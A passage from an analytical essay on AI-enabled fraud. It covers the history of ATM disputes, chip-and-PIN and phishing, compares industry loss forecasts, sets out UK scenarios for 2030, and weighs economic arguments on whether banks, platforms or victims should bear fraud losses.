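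A valid provenance record is good evidence that a particular device produced a file and that nobody has secretly altered it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of an AI image on a screen. And according to the forensic expert Lars Daniel, the vast majority of photographs submitted as evidence carry no provenance data.

Farid has suggested that AI companies store a fingerprint of every image they generate, according to GovTech, so that a court could ask them whether a disputed image was one of theirs. A match would be strong evidence of fabrication and might cost very little to obtain. The absence of a match would prove much less, since a forger could use software that keeps no records or edit the image enough to change its fingerprint.

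Provenance records could also give an advantage to whoever keeps them. Brinsa argues that courts will rely increasingly on a file's history, which often belongs to a company. A shop with its own security cameras can produce the original footage and system logs, while a customer who says she was injured there may have only a clip that a friend sent her. Messaging apps often remove metadata, and Capra lists missing metadata among the facts that could support a challenge. If courts treat missing records as suspicious before most phones create such records, people with genuine but ordinary files will need experts more often.

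## What happened when earlier technologies made fraud cheaper?

When a customer disputes a cash machine withdrawal, the bank holds the records that could settle the matter. Someone who has only a copy of a suspicious recording faces much the same problem, because the other side holds the evidence. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American and British banks handled disputed withdrawals in opposite ways. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) compares the two approaches. Its author, the computer scientist Ross Anderson, later led the 2012 study of cybercrime costs.

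### Cash machines

The American rule on disputed withdrawals grew out of a lawsuit by Dorothy Judd, who denied making several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. Citibank insisted that its system could not be wrong, but the judge ruled that this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. Federal rules then made banks refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was trying to cheat them. False claims by customers, known as first-party fraud, cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, according to Anderson in *Liability and Computer Security*, although British bankers predicted that such a rule would bring an avalanche of them.

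British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, were mistaken or had been robbed by a friend or relative. The banks argued that a computer fault would scatter disputed withdrawals around the country, whereas most took place near the customer's home or work. But dishonest staff at the local branch would have produced the same pattern.

In 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two withdrawals a day out of three million, or one in 1.5 million. Anderson (2015) recalled in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* that 2,000 customers were by then suing 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the banks later admitted an error rate of one in 34,000, about 44 times the minister's figure. Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000, which would mean that about a quarter of customers making weekly withdrawals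 would have a problem within 50 years.

Some customers who complained were worse off than if they had kept quiet. A police constable disputed six withdrawals totalling £460, and his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. It emerged at the trial that the bank had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions, but the court still convicted him. Two other prosecutions failed after the defence demanded the bank's security records and the bank refused.

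Although American banks bore the losses from fraud, they spent less on security than British banks did. British banks bought tamper-resistant hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks relied on software and installed cameras at cash machines in high-risk areas. Anderson concluded that the British hardware was mainly useful for blaming customers, because a bank could point to it in a dispute.

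According to *Security Economics*, the economist Hal Varian suggested to Ross Anderson that British banks had grown careless because their customers bore the losses from fraud, which is a case of moral hazard. Anderson wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that American banks suffered much less fraud and spent their smaller security budgets more effectively.

Anderson based this well-known comparison on interviews, court cases and published reports, not on fraud rates from the two countries, and the customers suing the British banks had hired him as an expert. The $15,000 figure is good evidence that refunds were affordable, and the revised error rate is good evidence that British banks had understated their problems. It is unknown how much less fraud American banks suffered.

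### Chip cards in Britain

The magnetic strip on a bank card holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so an old code is useless. British banks introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2006 and replaced the customer's signature with a PIN.

| Year | Card fraud losses | Loss per £100 spent | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases |
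|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £504m | 14.1p | – | – |
| 2008 | £610m | 12p | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2010 | £365m | – | £47.6m | £226.9m |
| 2016 | £618m | 8.4p | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £595m | 5.7p | £4.7m | £423.5m |

The early figures come from the payments industry's own releases, reported by Electronic Payments International, Professional Security and PYMNTS. The later figures come from UK Finance. Remote purchases are those thieves make online, by phone or by post with stolen card details.

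Losses in 2025 were 18% higher than in 2004, but people were spending about three times as much on their cards, so the loss per £100 spent fell by 60%. At the 2004 rate, criminals would have taken about £1.5 billion in 2025. Not all of this improvement came from chips, because banks also became better at detecting suspicious payments.

The changeover briefly made fraud easier. Losses rose 20% in 2004, which the industry attributed to criminals stealing as much as they could before the new system started. Losses from cards intercepted in the post rose 62% to £72.9 million as unusually large numbers of new cards were mailed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* (2005).

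Total UK card fraud losses fell 13% in 2005, but remote purchase fraud rose 21% (Pinsent Masons, *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*, 2006). Fraud had moved from a protected channel to a less protected one, a pattern called displacement. By 2007 total losses had reached a new record, even though the industry had spent more than £1 billion on chip and PIN cards and terminals (American Banker, *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*).

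Counterfeiting also increased at first, although chips were supposed to stop it. The article *EMV* (2014), named after the international standard for chip cards, explains why. Customers who had used their PIN only at cash machines began typing it into shop terminals too, and criminals tampered with the terminals to record it. Most British chips also held a copy of the data on the magnetic strip. With that copy and the PIN, a criminal could make a magnetic strip card and withdraw cash wherever machines still accepted such cards.

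Counterfeit fraud took five years to fall back to its earlier level. It began to drop sharply in 2009, which the industry attributed to the spread of chip terminals abroad. Losses at shops in Britain, where most terminals already read chips, fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International.

Remote purchase fraud fell too, by 31% between 2008 and 2010, as more online shops asked customers for a password that the bank checked. Part of the recorded fall may reflect a shift in liability from banks to customers, which Anderson and colleagues suspected in their 2012 study. According to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, an article on a security research blog, some banks made customers liable for payments that used the password, and the industry's figures left out losses that banks refused to refund.

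### The American liability shift

The United States adopted chip cards about ten years after Britain. In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced that from 1 October 2015 a shop without a chip terminal would bear the loss if someone used a counterfeit of a chip card there. Until then, the bank that issued the card had normally borne it. The number of merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, according to Visa (2019).

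*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), a Federal Reserve study, reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total fraud per $100 spent hardly changed, going from 13.55 to 13.46 cents.

Displacement from in-person fraud can't explain all of the rise in American remote fraud, though these figures are often taken as proof that chips pushed fraud online. Remote fraud rose by $400 million more than in-person fraud fell, and online shopping was growing at the same time. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) therefore measures remote fraud as a share of remote spending. On debit cards using networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the rate rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift and by less than 2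 cents in the two years after it. Many other countries, by contrast, had seen a surge. The data cover only debit cards, and fraud on credit cards may have moved online faster.

Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud remained easy. They could still copy magnetic stripes, and a stolen card often worked without a PIN. American shops and banks also had better online defences in 2015 than British ones had in 2005.

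Sources disagree on whether chip cards reduced counterfeit fraud in the US. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud was 62% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 across all US merchants, and 87% lower at those that had finished upgrading. The Kansas City Fed found that counterfeit fraud on debit cards using the same kind of network as Visa fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back at 9.1 cents by 2021. The rate in Australia and France was about 0.1 cents.

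Visa compared only two months, the later one in 2019, and its figures appear to include credit cards. It also had an interest in showing that the upgrade had worked. The debit data cover a longer period and adjust for growth in spending, so they are better evidence of what happened on debit cards. One likely cause of the rebound is that criminals made strip cards with damaged chips so that the terminal would read the strip.

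The new rule shifted losses more than it reduced them. By 2021, shops were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud on these debit cards, and the issuing banks 4.3 cents. In February 2026 the Kansas City Fed reported that fraud had fallen slightly by 2023, to 14.2 cents per $100. Shops and banks both lost less than in 2021, but cardholders lost more.

### Phishing and business email compromise

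Phishing uses fake messages, usually emails, to trick people into revealing passwords or card details. It became a serious problem for British banks during the chip and PIN rollout. Online banking fraud cost £14.5 million in the first half of 2005, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005). In 2008 it cost £52.5 million, more than twice as much as in 2007, and the industry mainly blamed phishing (IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent*).

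A stolen password is useless if the bank also asks for a code that changes each time. European banks issued millions of small card readers that generated such codes, and later sent codes by text message. British online banking losses fell to £39.6 million in 2012. They later rose, but in 2025 they were the lowest since 2011. These figures are total losses rather than a share of the money moved online, so they understate the improvement if that amount was growing.

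Criminals responded by asking customers for the code as well, or by persuading them to make the payment themselves. In business email compromise, criminals use the second method on companies. According to the FBI's annual reports, American losses from it were about $250 million in 2015, $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025. Losses grew about elevenfold before ChatGPT was released, and by only about 11% in the three years after that. Language models are especially good at writing emails, so this is some of the clearest evidence that better text alone doesn't make losses rise sharply, though companies may also have become more careful over the same period.

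These losses are hard to express as a share of payments because the official American rates leave them out. Gerdes and colleagues found that fraud on automated bank transfers was 0.08 cents per $100 in both 2012 and 2015. They counted only unauthorised fraud, so their figures would exclude $1 million that an employee sent to a criminal after reading a fake invoice. The fraud rate could therefore stay flat while this kind of deception spread.

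The victims usually bore the loss, because banks had carried out a genuine instruction and insurers often set low limits on cover for such payments, as Mississippi Silicon discovered. Banks therefore had little financial reason to check whether the name on an invoice matched the account receiving the money. British banks began introducing that check in 2020, about 15 years after phishing became a problem.

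The check on account names seems to have helped. Scams that divert a payment meant for a real payee, such as a supplier or the customer's own bank, made up more than half of British authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Over the same period, criminals took more through fake investments, goods and relationships, in which the account name matches the one the victim expects. Losses to those scams reached £437 million in 2025, up 35% from 2024.

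### Why defences took so long

In each of these episodes, the technical fix existed years before losses fell. A defence against card copying does little if criminals can use copied cards in places that haven't adopted it. British banks had to wait for foreign cash machines and shops to read chips. Electronic Payments International reported that 47% of cross-border counterfeit transactions on British debit cards in 2014 took place in the United States. American petrol stations, where criminals often fit devices that copy magnetic strips, were exempt from the liability shift until October 2020.

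Companies also invested first in preventing the fraud they would otherwise have to pay for. American shops bought chip terminals once they became liable for counterfeit fraud. In Britain, a few large banks bore most of the losses from in-person fraud, and they paid for chips. Thousands of merchants shared the losses from remote purchase fraud, and much less was invested in preventing it, even after it had grown to more than half of all card fraud. But making companies liable doesn't guarantee that they will spend well. British banks bought expensive PIN hardware partly to avoid liability.

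Businesses may have to keep paying for a defence against fraud long after the fraud has fallen. Counterfeit cards cost Britain only £4.7 million in 2025, but banks still have to put a chip in every card and shops still need terminals to read it. If they stopped, counterfeiting would probably rise again, so the low figure doesn't mean the money is wasted.

In the United States, the cost of processing debit payments has fallen since 2011, but the cost of preventing fraud on those payments has risen, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Large issuers spent a cent or less on fraud prevention for 34.5% of their transactions in 2021, but for only 10.6% in 2023.

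### How AI differs from a copied card

A payment terminal can distinguish a genuine chip from a copied magnetic strip without any information about the people involved, but no such test exists for a conversation. If a customer trusts a fake investment adviser, the card, the code and the customer are all genuine. AI-enabled scams therefore resemble phishing more than counterfeiting, and the history of phishing suggests that each new check will stop some scams, and criminals will then concentrate on others.

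A security check can limit losses without stopping the deception, as one-time codes have done for British card payments. The average loss per case has fallen, but cases of card fraud more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 3.8 million. AI could push that number higher by making it cheap to deceive many people for small amounts.

Photographs are a closer parallel to chip cards. A camera that digitally signs its pictures makes alterations detectable, just as a chip makes copying the card useless. But as long as insurers and courts have to accept unsigned pictures, a forger can submit one of those, much as card thieves went on using the magnetic strip. The British and American experience with chip cards suggests that signed photographs would do little to reduce fraud until most honest people had cameras that produced them.

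Defences against AI-enabled fraud may arrive faster than chips did because a bank can update its detection software, and use AI in it, without replacing millions of cards and terminals. In Britain, attempted card fraud rose 26% between 2022 and 2025, from £1.53 billion to £1.93 billion, but losses rose only 7%. Banks stopped 64% of the attempted amount in 2022 and 69% in 2025. These percentages depend on the banks' own estimates of what they prevented, but the loss per £100 spent also fell slightly, from 6.0p to 5.7p.

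Banks had less success when customers sent the money themselves. APP losses rose 19% over the same three years, even though banks were using many of the same detection tools.

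## How much fraud should we expect, and who will carry the cost?

British losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud kept rising in the first half of 2026, up 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses to unauthorised fraud fell 2%, and total payment fraud losses rose 8%.

APP losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, but no higher than in the previous six months. A 22% rise to £316 million implies losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about £317 million of that year's £576 million for the second half. The time of year may affect this comparison.

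Forecasts of fraud losses depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. In 2025, total UK payment fraud grew 4% to £1.28 billion, while losses reported to the FBI grew 26%. If UK losses kept growing at 4% a year, they would reach £1.56 billion in 2030. At 26% a year, they would reach about £4.1 billion.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

In May 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte scored the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks by how exposed each is to generative AI. It then used past trends and its own specialists' opinions to assume a growth rate for each type in conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Its article doesn't list the scores or the rates.

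Deloitte's $12.3 billion for 2023 can't be AI fraud alone, because it is about 14 times the AI-related losses that the FBI counted in 2025. The forecast covers nearly every kind of internet fraud, and on that reading it has been close so far. Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year implies $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. To reach $40 billion in 2027, losses would have to grow by 38% in each of the two remaining years. If they keep growing at the 2025 rate, they will reach about $33 billion.

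The forecast has been much less accurate for business email compromise, which Deloitte singled out as vulnerable to AI. In Deloitte's aggressive scenario, these losses grow from $2.7 billion in 2022 to $11.5 billion in 2027. At a constant growth rate, they would have reached about $6.4 billion in 2025, but victims reported $3.0 billion. The total for all fraud stayed close to the forecast mainly because of investment scams.

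Other companies have repeated the $40 billion figure with less care. *AI and Payments Fraud*, an article by the American bank BNY, attributes it to the generative AI "used in deepfakes", though deepfakes are only one way criminals use the technology.

### Bank losses of $58.3 billion

Juniper Research's *Fraud to Cost Financial Institutions $58.3 Billion by 2030 Globally* (2025) forecasts a 153% rise from $23 billion in 2025, or about 20% a year. The contents list of the full study, *Fraud Detection & Prevention in Banking Market*, describes the $58.3 billion as the value of fraudulent banking and money transfer transactions. Customers bear part of that, so the figure doesn't measure what banks lose, despite the title.

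Juniper Research's edition from the previous year, *Fraud Detection & Prevention in Banking*, also forecast a 153% rise over five years, from $19 billion in 2024. At that rate, losses would reach $23 billion after one year, which is the later edition's starting point. Juniper may have moved the same curve forward by a year without checking it against new losses. The full study, which includes a section on methodology, costs $5,865.

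Juniper's older forecasts are hard to check because it has changed what it counts. It expected online fraud to rise from $22 billion in 2018 to $48 billion by 2023, according to Chain Store Age's *Juniper*. That total included online shopping and airline tickets. The 2024 edition covered only banking and money transfers, and forecast that fraud in those areas would reach $48 billion in 2029.

### The forecast for six countries

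ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, forecast in 2024 that APP losses in six countries with fast payment systems would reach $7.6 billion by 2028, growing 12% a year. The six are the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. ACI's announcement gives a growth rate for each country but doesn't explain how ACI and its partner, the data company GlobalData, chose these rates.

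Brazil accounts for almost half of the projected increase. ACI expects losses there to grow 38% a year, from almost $380 million to $1.9 billion, although elsewhere the same announcement gives the whole five-year rise as "almost 40%". Without Brazil, combined losses are forecast to grow about 7% a year.

An earlier edition of this forecast now looks much too high. In 2022, ACI Worldwide's *Growth in APP Scams Expected To Double by 2026* forecast losses of $5.25 billion in the US, UK and India by 2026. The 2024 edition forecasts only $4.5 billion for the same three countries in 2028. Computer Weekly's *APP fraud volumes expected to double by 2026, says report* gives the British part of the 2022 forecast as $1.56 billion. If British losses in the second half of 2026 are between their first-half level and 22% above their level in the second half of 2025, the British total for 2026 will be between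 $840 million and $930 million.

By contrast, ACI's 2024 forecast for the UK was too low. It was $811 million for 2028, but the UK will probably pass that in 2026, partly because the pound has strengthened.

Forecasts can also differ because they count different things. In a later forecast, Deloitte expects Americans to lose $14.9 billion to APP fraud in 2028, or $18.2 billion if AI-driven scams outpace defences. ACI expects $3.1 billion. ACI started from Payments Dive's figure of $2.16 billion for 2023. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *A Note from the Editors for This Special Fraud Issue* gives a similar figure for 2024, when Americans reported losing $2.09 billion through bank transfers and payments. Deloitte started from $8.3 billion across 20 types of scam, a total that probably includes losses through cryptocurrency and other ways of paying.

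### The forecasts that came closest

The Nilson Report, a trade publication on payment cards, has a better record. Its *Card Fraud Losses Reach $21.84 Billion in 2015* forecast worldwide card fraud of $31.67 billion for 2020. Actual losses were about $28.4 billion, judging by the subsequent 14% rise to $32.34 billion reported in its *Payment Card Fraud Losses Reach $32.34 Billion* (2022), so the forecast was 12% too high. Its next five-year forecast was $35.67 billion for 2023, according to The Paypers' *USD 27.85 bln losses reached in payment card fraud* (2019). Payments Dive reported losses of $33.83 billion for that year, so this forecast was 5% too high.

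Card fraud grew 20.6% in 2015. Projecting that rate forward would have given almost $56 billion for 2020, nearly twice the actual figure. Juniper assumes almost exactly the same growth rate in its current forecast.

Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) reports that losses fell 1.2% in 2024 and forecasts that they will reach $41 billion in 2030. That is growth of 3.5% a year, slower than the growth it forecasts for card spending. But banks control card fraud better than any other kind, so these figures are a poor guide to future losses from scams in which customers send the money themselves.

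### Three scenarios for 2030

The UK is the best country for a forecast because UK Finance publishes losses, refunds and prevented fraud every year. For APP fraud, a simple model is:

**losses = payments × attempts per payment × success rate × share not stopped × average loss**

The success rate is the share of attempts that persuade the victim, and the next term is the share of the resulting payments that banks fail to stop. The average loss per case was about £2,300 in both 2025 and early 2026, so the model keeps it constant. The multipliers compare 2030 with 2025.

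| | Controls keep pace | A lag, then control | Sustained growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | ×1.2 | ×1.2 | ×1.2 |
| Attempts per payment | ×3 | ×4 | ×5 |
| Success rate | ×0.6 | ×0.6 | ×0.7 |
| Share not stopped | ×0.5 | ×0.6 | ×0.8 |
| **APP losses in 2030** | £0.62bn (×1.08) | £1.00bn (×1.73) | £1.94bn (×3.36) |
| **Unauthorised losses in 2030** | £0.64bn (−2% a year) | £0.70bn (no change) | £1.03bn (+8% a year) |
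| **Total in 2030** | £1.26bn | £1.70bn | £2.97bn |
| **Probability (a judgement)** | 35% | 45% | 20% |

Only the growth in payments is based on a long record. UK Finance's loss rates imply that card spending rose about 4% a year between 2016 and 2025, and the model assumes that bank transfers will grow at the same pace.

The assumptions about attempts are much weaker. BioCatch's count of attempted scams rose 62% in 2025 while confirmed APP cases rose 7%, which suggests that the share of attempts ending in a loss fell by about a third in one year. The two counts cover different banks, so this estimate is rough. Five years of 62% growth would multiply attempts by 11. The model uses slower growth because criminals still need accounts to receive the money, and in every scenario it lowers the success rate as targeting widens.

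BNY expects the opposite, with attempts flat or slightly down over the next year or two while losses rise. It cites identity checks, where fraud attempts became less common overall but the sophisticated share rose from 10% to 28% in a year. British scams haven't followed that pattern so far, since authorised push payment (APP) cases rose 25% in the first half of 2026, slightly faster than losses.

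In the first scenario, controls keep pace with criminals, and losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud stay near their early-2026 level. In the second, APP losses grow 20% a year until 2028 and then level off, because banks and online platforms take several years to adopt defences that work, as happened with chip cards. In the third, criminals adapt faster than banks throughout, and unauthorised fraud starts rising too.

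The main evidence for the first scenario is that total British losses stayed between £1.17 billion and £1.31 billion every year from 2020 to 2025. Satyam and colleagues also found, though only in a simulation, that bots posing as victims gain the advantage when both sides improve equally fast. The lag scenario gets a higher probability because APP losses have grown about 20% a year since 2024, and the defences against fake investments are poor.

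Sustained growth would require total losses to rise 18% a year for five years, but the largest annual rise since 2020 was 9%. A one-in-five chance is still reasonable because the models that can run a scam conversation for a cent or two are very new, and the loss data may not yet show their effect.

The average for 2030, weighted by these probabilities, is £1.8 billion, which means losses grow by 7% a year. If losses without AI would have grown in line with payments, to £1.54 billion, AI would account for about 10% of losses in the lag scenario and 48% under sustained growth. If controls keep pace, losses would be lower than without AI, because AI would have helped banks more than criminals.

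### Who would carry the added cost

The next table divides the extra annual cost in 2030, compared with 2025, among the people who would end up paying it.

| Who ends up paying | Controls keep pace | A lag, then control | Sustained growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | £20m | £150m | £480m | Refund data |
| Bank customers | £390m | £620m | £1,510m | Refund data, assumed prevention costs and pass-through |
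| Banks' owners | £100m | £150m | £380m | As for bank customers |
| Shops and shoppers | −£20m | £0 | £90m | Worldwide data from 2015 |
| Policyholders | £60m | £170m | £580m | Assumption |
| Litigants | £10m | £20m | £80m | Assumption |
| Taxpayers | under £5m | under £10m | £20m | Assumption |
| **Total (rounded)** | £550m | £1,120m | £3,140m | |

The estimate of the victims' share is the best supported. Banks returned 65% of APP losses in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, so victims bore the other 35%. Banks recover some of the returned money from criminals' accounts, so refunds cost them slightly less than assumed in the table.

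Banks refund almost every customer for unauthorised fraud. The table assigns 72% of the cost to banks and 28% to shops, the worldwide split that the Nilson Report gave for card fraud in 2015. The British split today may be quite different.

Banks also have to pay for prevention. The Home Office estimates this cost at £0.9 billion a year. The table adds £500 million to that in the first two scenarios and £770 million in the third, where spending rises by 85.5%, the increase Juniper forecasts worldwide. If controls keep pace, prevention accounts for nearly all of the added cost.

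The table is based on the assumption that banks recover 80% of their costs from customers, which is close to the Staples result for industry-wide costs. In the lag scenario, customers would then pay £620 million, or about £11 a year for each British adult. If banks recovered 50%, customers and owners would each pay about £390 million. UK rules split refunds between the sending and receiving banks (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026), so a bank that opens many accounts for criminals pays more than its rivals.

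The insurance figures assume that insurers pay out about as much on undetected fraud as they detect, £1.16 billion a year, and that AI and other causes raise this by 5%, 15% or 50%. For courts, the table assumes 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 extra disputes a year over whether evidence is genuine, each costing the parties £8,000 and taxpayers £2,000. These numbers show only the likely scale. A litigant who loses a case because of a fake would lose far more than the cost of an expert.

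These estimates exclude the cost of shops' own fraud checks and the harm to honest customers whose payments banks refuse, because no reliable estimate of either exists. Both would probably increase in every scenario, so shops and honest customers each carry a larger share of the total cost than shown here.

Victims could also bear more than the table shows. UK Finance reports that victims got back 48% of the money they lost to investment scams in 2025, compared with 78% for purchase scams. If investment scams caused all the growth in the third scenario, victims would bear about £710 million of it instead of £480 million. The consumer group Which? also points to sharp rises in transfers within the same bank and transfers abroad, neither of which the compulsory refund scheme covers.

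Weaker refund rules would matter more than any of these adjustments. If British banks refunded only 12% of APP losses, the share of disputed scam payments that three large Zelle banks refunded in 2023, victims would bear £1.2 billion of the added losses under sustained growth. In the European Economic Area, fraud on credit transfers rose 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, and users bore a "substantial" share of payment fraud losses, according to Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA*.

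### What would tell the scenarios apart by 2028

UK Finance's next annual report will provide an early test of these scenarios. APP losses for the whole of 2026 should be about £630 million if controls are keeping pace, £690 million in the lag scenario and £730 million under sustained growth. The figures for 2027, due in 2028, should separate the scenarios more clearly.

| UK figure | 2025 | 2027 if controls keep pace | 2027 in a lag | 2027 under sustained growth |
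|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP losses | £576m | £620m | £830m | £940m |
| Unauthorised losses | £703m | £680m | £700m | £820m |
| Card fraud per £100 spent | 5.7p | 5.1p | 5.3p | 6.1p |

By then, APP losses alone won't reliably distinguish a lag from sustained growth. Unauthorised fraud is a more useful measure, because a clear rise would mean criminals were also beating the defences that have worked best so far.

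The share of APP losses that banks refund will show whether victims are bearing more of the losses. A fall from 65% to below 55% would suggest that fraud was moving to payments outside the refund scheme. The FBI's figures for 2027 will show whether US losses reached the $40 billion Deloitte projected. The share of losses in complaints that mention AI, 4.3% in 2025, will be a better guide to AI's role, though it will also rise if victims get better at recognising AI.

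The most useful evidence for insurance would be a rate filing with a figure for AI-enabled fraud. For courts, it would be a repeat of the survey in which 15 of 931 federal judges had seen a deepfake challenge. If 150 judges reported one in 2028, the assumption of 10,000 extra disputes a year would look much more realistic for Britain too.

Counts of fraud cases are less reliable. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for a first half. But UK Finance's count of unauthorised fraud cases fell 17% over the same six months.

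## Who should pay for preventing fraud?

In all three scenarios for 2030, British bank customers pay the largest share of the added cost. A different law could put more of the cost on victims, on the telecoms firms and online platforms through which criminals reach them, on AI developers or on taxpayers. The choice also affects how much fraud happens.

### The cheapest way to stop a scam

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply, bear that loss. That party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the loss.

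Suppose a criminal advertises fake concert tickets on a social media platform, and ten people are about to pay £50 each. The platform could check the advertiser for £20, or £2 per victim. The bank could stop each payment for £5 in staff time and delays. Each customer could investigate the seller for £20 worth of their time.

| Who bears the loss | What happens | Cost per scam |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | It checks the advertiser | £2 |
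| Bank | It stops the payment | £5 |
| Customer who knows the risk | She investigates the seller | £20 |
| Customer who doesn't know the risk | She loses the money | £50 |

The platform can prevent the fraud at the lowest cost here. Making the bank liable by mistake wastes only £3, while leaving the loss with customers wastes £18 or £48.

In theory, a liable bank could pay the platform between £2 and £5 to check the advertiser, and both would gain. The economist Ronald Coase made this kind of bargaining famous. But the platform would have to negotiate with every bank whose customers might see the advert, and each bank would rather let the others pay.

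The answer changes if nobody knows in advance where a scam will start. Suppose only 60% of ticket scams begin on the platform. If the platform alone is liable, it stops those for £2 each and the other 40% succeed, for an average cost of £21.20 per scam. If the bank alone is liable, it can stop all of them for £5 each. The cheapest arrangement makes the platform liable for scams that start there and the bank liable for the rest, at an average of £3.20 per scam. But if establishing where each scam began costs more than £1.80, making the bank liable for every scam is cheaper.

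Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a less demanding test in 1972. They asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of the accident and act on the comparison. Banks do well on this test because they see thousands of fraudulent payments and can try out different checks, whereas most victims see one scam.

### When more than one party has to act

Often no single precaution is enough. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed accidents in which both sides can take care in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The aim is to minimise:

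**total cost = x + y + p(x, y) × L**

Here *x* and *y* are the amounts the two parties spend on care, *p* is the chance of a loss given that spending, and *L* is the size of the loss. The value of each party's care depends on how much the other party spends.

Suppose the platform's £2 check stops only 60% of the £50 ticket scams, and the bank's £5 check stops 70% of those that reach it.

| Who takes care | Spending | Average loss | Total |
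|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £50 | £50 |
| Platform only | £2 | £20 | £22 |
| Bank only | £5 | £15 | £20 |
| Both | £7 | £6 | £13 |

If the bank alone is liable, the platform does nothing and the total cost is £20. Splitting losses equally gets both to act. The platform's check then costs £2 and cuts the average loss by £9, saving the platform £4.50. The bank's check costs £5 and cuts the average loss by £14, saving the bank £7.

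Splitting the loss stops working when precautions are more expensive. If the platform's check cost £5 and the bank's cost £8, the total cost would still be lowest, at £19, if both acted. But the platform would act only if it bore at least 56% of the loss, and the bank only if it bore at least 57%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split would lead both to act.

Shavell's analysis suggests that the law can avoid this problem by setting a standard of care and making any party that falls short pay the whole loss, so each party has the full amount at stake. This works well if the regulator knows what reasonable care is. But when criminals change their methods, a bank can meet every duty on an outdated list, fail to stop the new scams and owe nothing. If it had to refund victims regardless of fault, it would save money by finding a better defence.

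In Shavell's model, none of the liability rules gets both sides to do the right amount of a risky activity. For example, a platform that escapes liability by following the rules has little reason to carry fewer risky adverts, and a customer who expects a refund has little reason to pay a stranger by card instead of by bank transfer.

### How much should victims bear?

The best argument for leaving victims with part of the loss is moral hazard, and it is strongest for investment scams. Suppose an offer promises a £500 profit on £1,000, and the customer thinks it has a 40% chance of being a scam. On average, she would lose £100 by accepting without refunds but gain £300 with full refunds, so an offer she should have refused becomes attractive.

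This reasoning hardly applies to someone who thinks that her bank has called and that she is moving her savings to safety. She isn't weighing a profit against a risk, so the prospect of a refund is unlikely to make her less careful.

The case for refunds also depends on the size of the loss. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of your wealth hurts equally however rich you are. On that assumption, taking £10,000 from one person with £12,000 does about 2.2 times as much harm as taking £1 from each of 10,000 such people. Spreading the loss would be worthwhile even if refunds made customers so careless that total losses doubled. For a £100 loss, spreading it is worth only about 0.4% of the loss, which wouldn't cover the cost of processing the refund. This supports refunding large losses while leaving victims to bear a small fixed amount of each loss.

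The law can also refuse refunds to people who were extremely careless. In June 2026, Singapore's Small Claims Tribunal dismissed a man's claim for $3,456 lost to credit card phishing (Toh, 2026, *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed*). The tribunal said that ignoring repeated warnings from the bank was gross negligence, but that sharing card details or a passcode in a scam was not. This distinction is sensible because reading an alert takes a customer far less effort than investigating a stranger.

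Better fakes should make it harder to prove that a customer was grossly negligent. The agreed text of the new EU payment rules lists the "innovativeness and complexity of the fraud" among the factors to consider, along with whether the bank gave clear and specific warnings (European Parliament, *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations*, 2026). A convincing cloned voice would therefore help a customer's case, and so would a vague pop-up warning that she had seen many times.

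Who holds the money during the dispute also matters. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman selling something online whose supposed buyer sent her to a copy of her bank's website. The thief used her login details to take about €700. In October, the court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, though it can try to recover the money from her later. Few customers or banks would sue over €700, so whoever has the money first will usually keep it.

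The new EU rules will weaken this protection. A bank with good reasons to suspect a customer of gross negligence will have 15 business days to investigate before it either refunds them or explains its refusal.

### Do scams start where someone could stop them?

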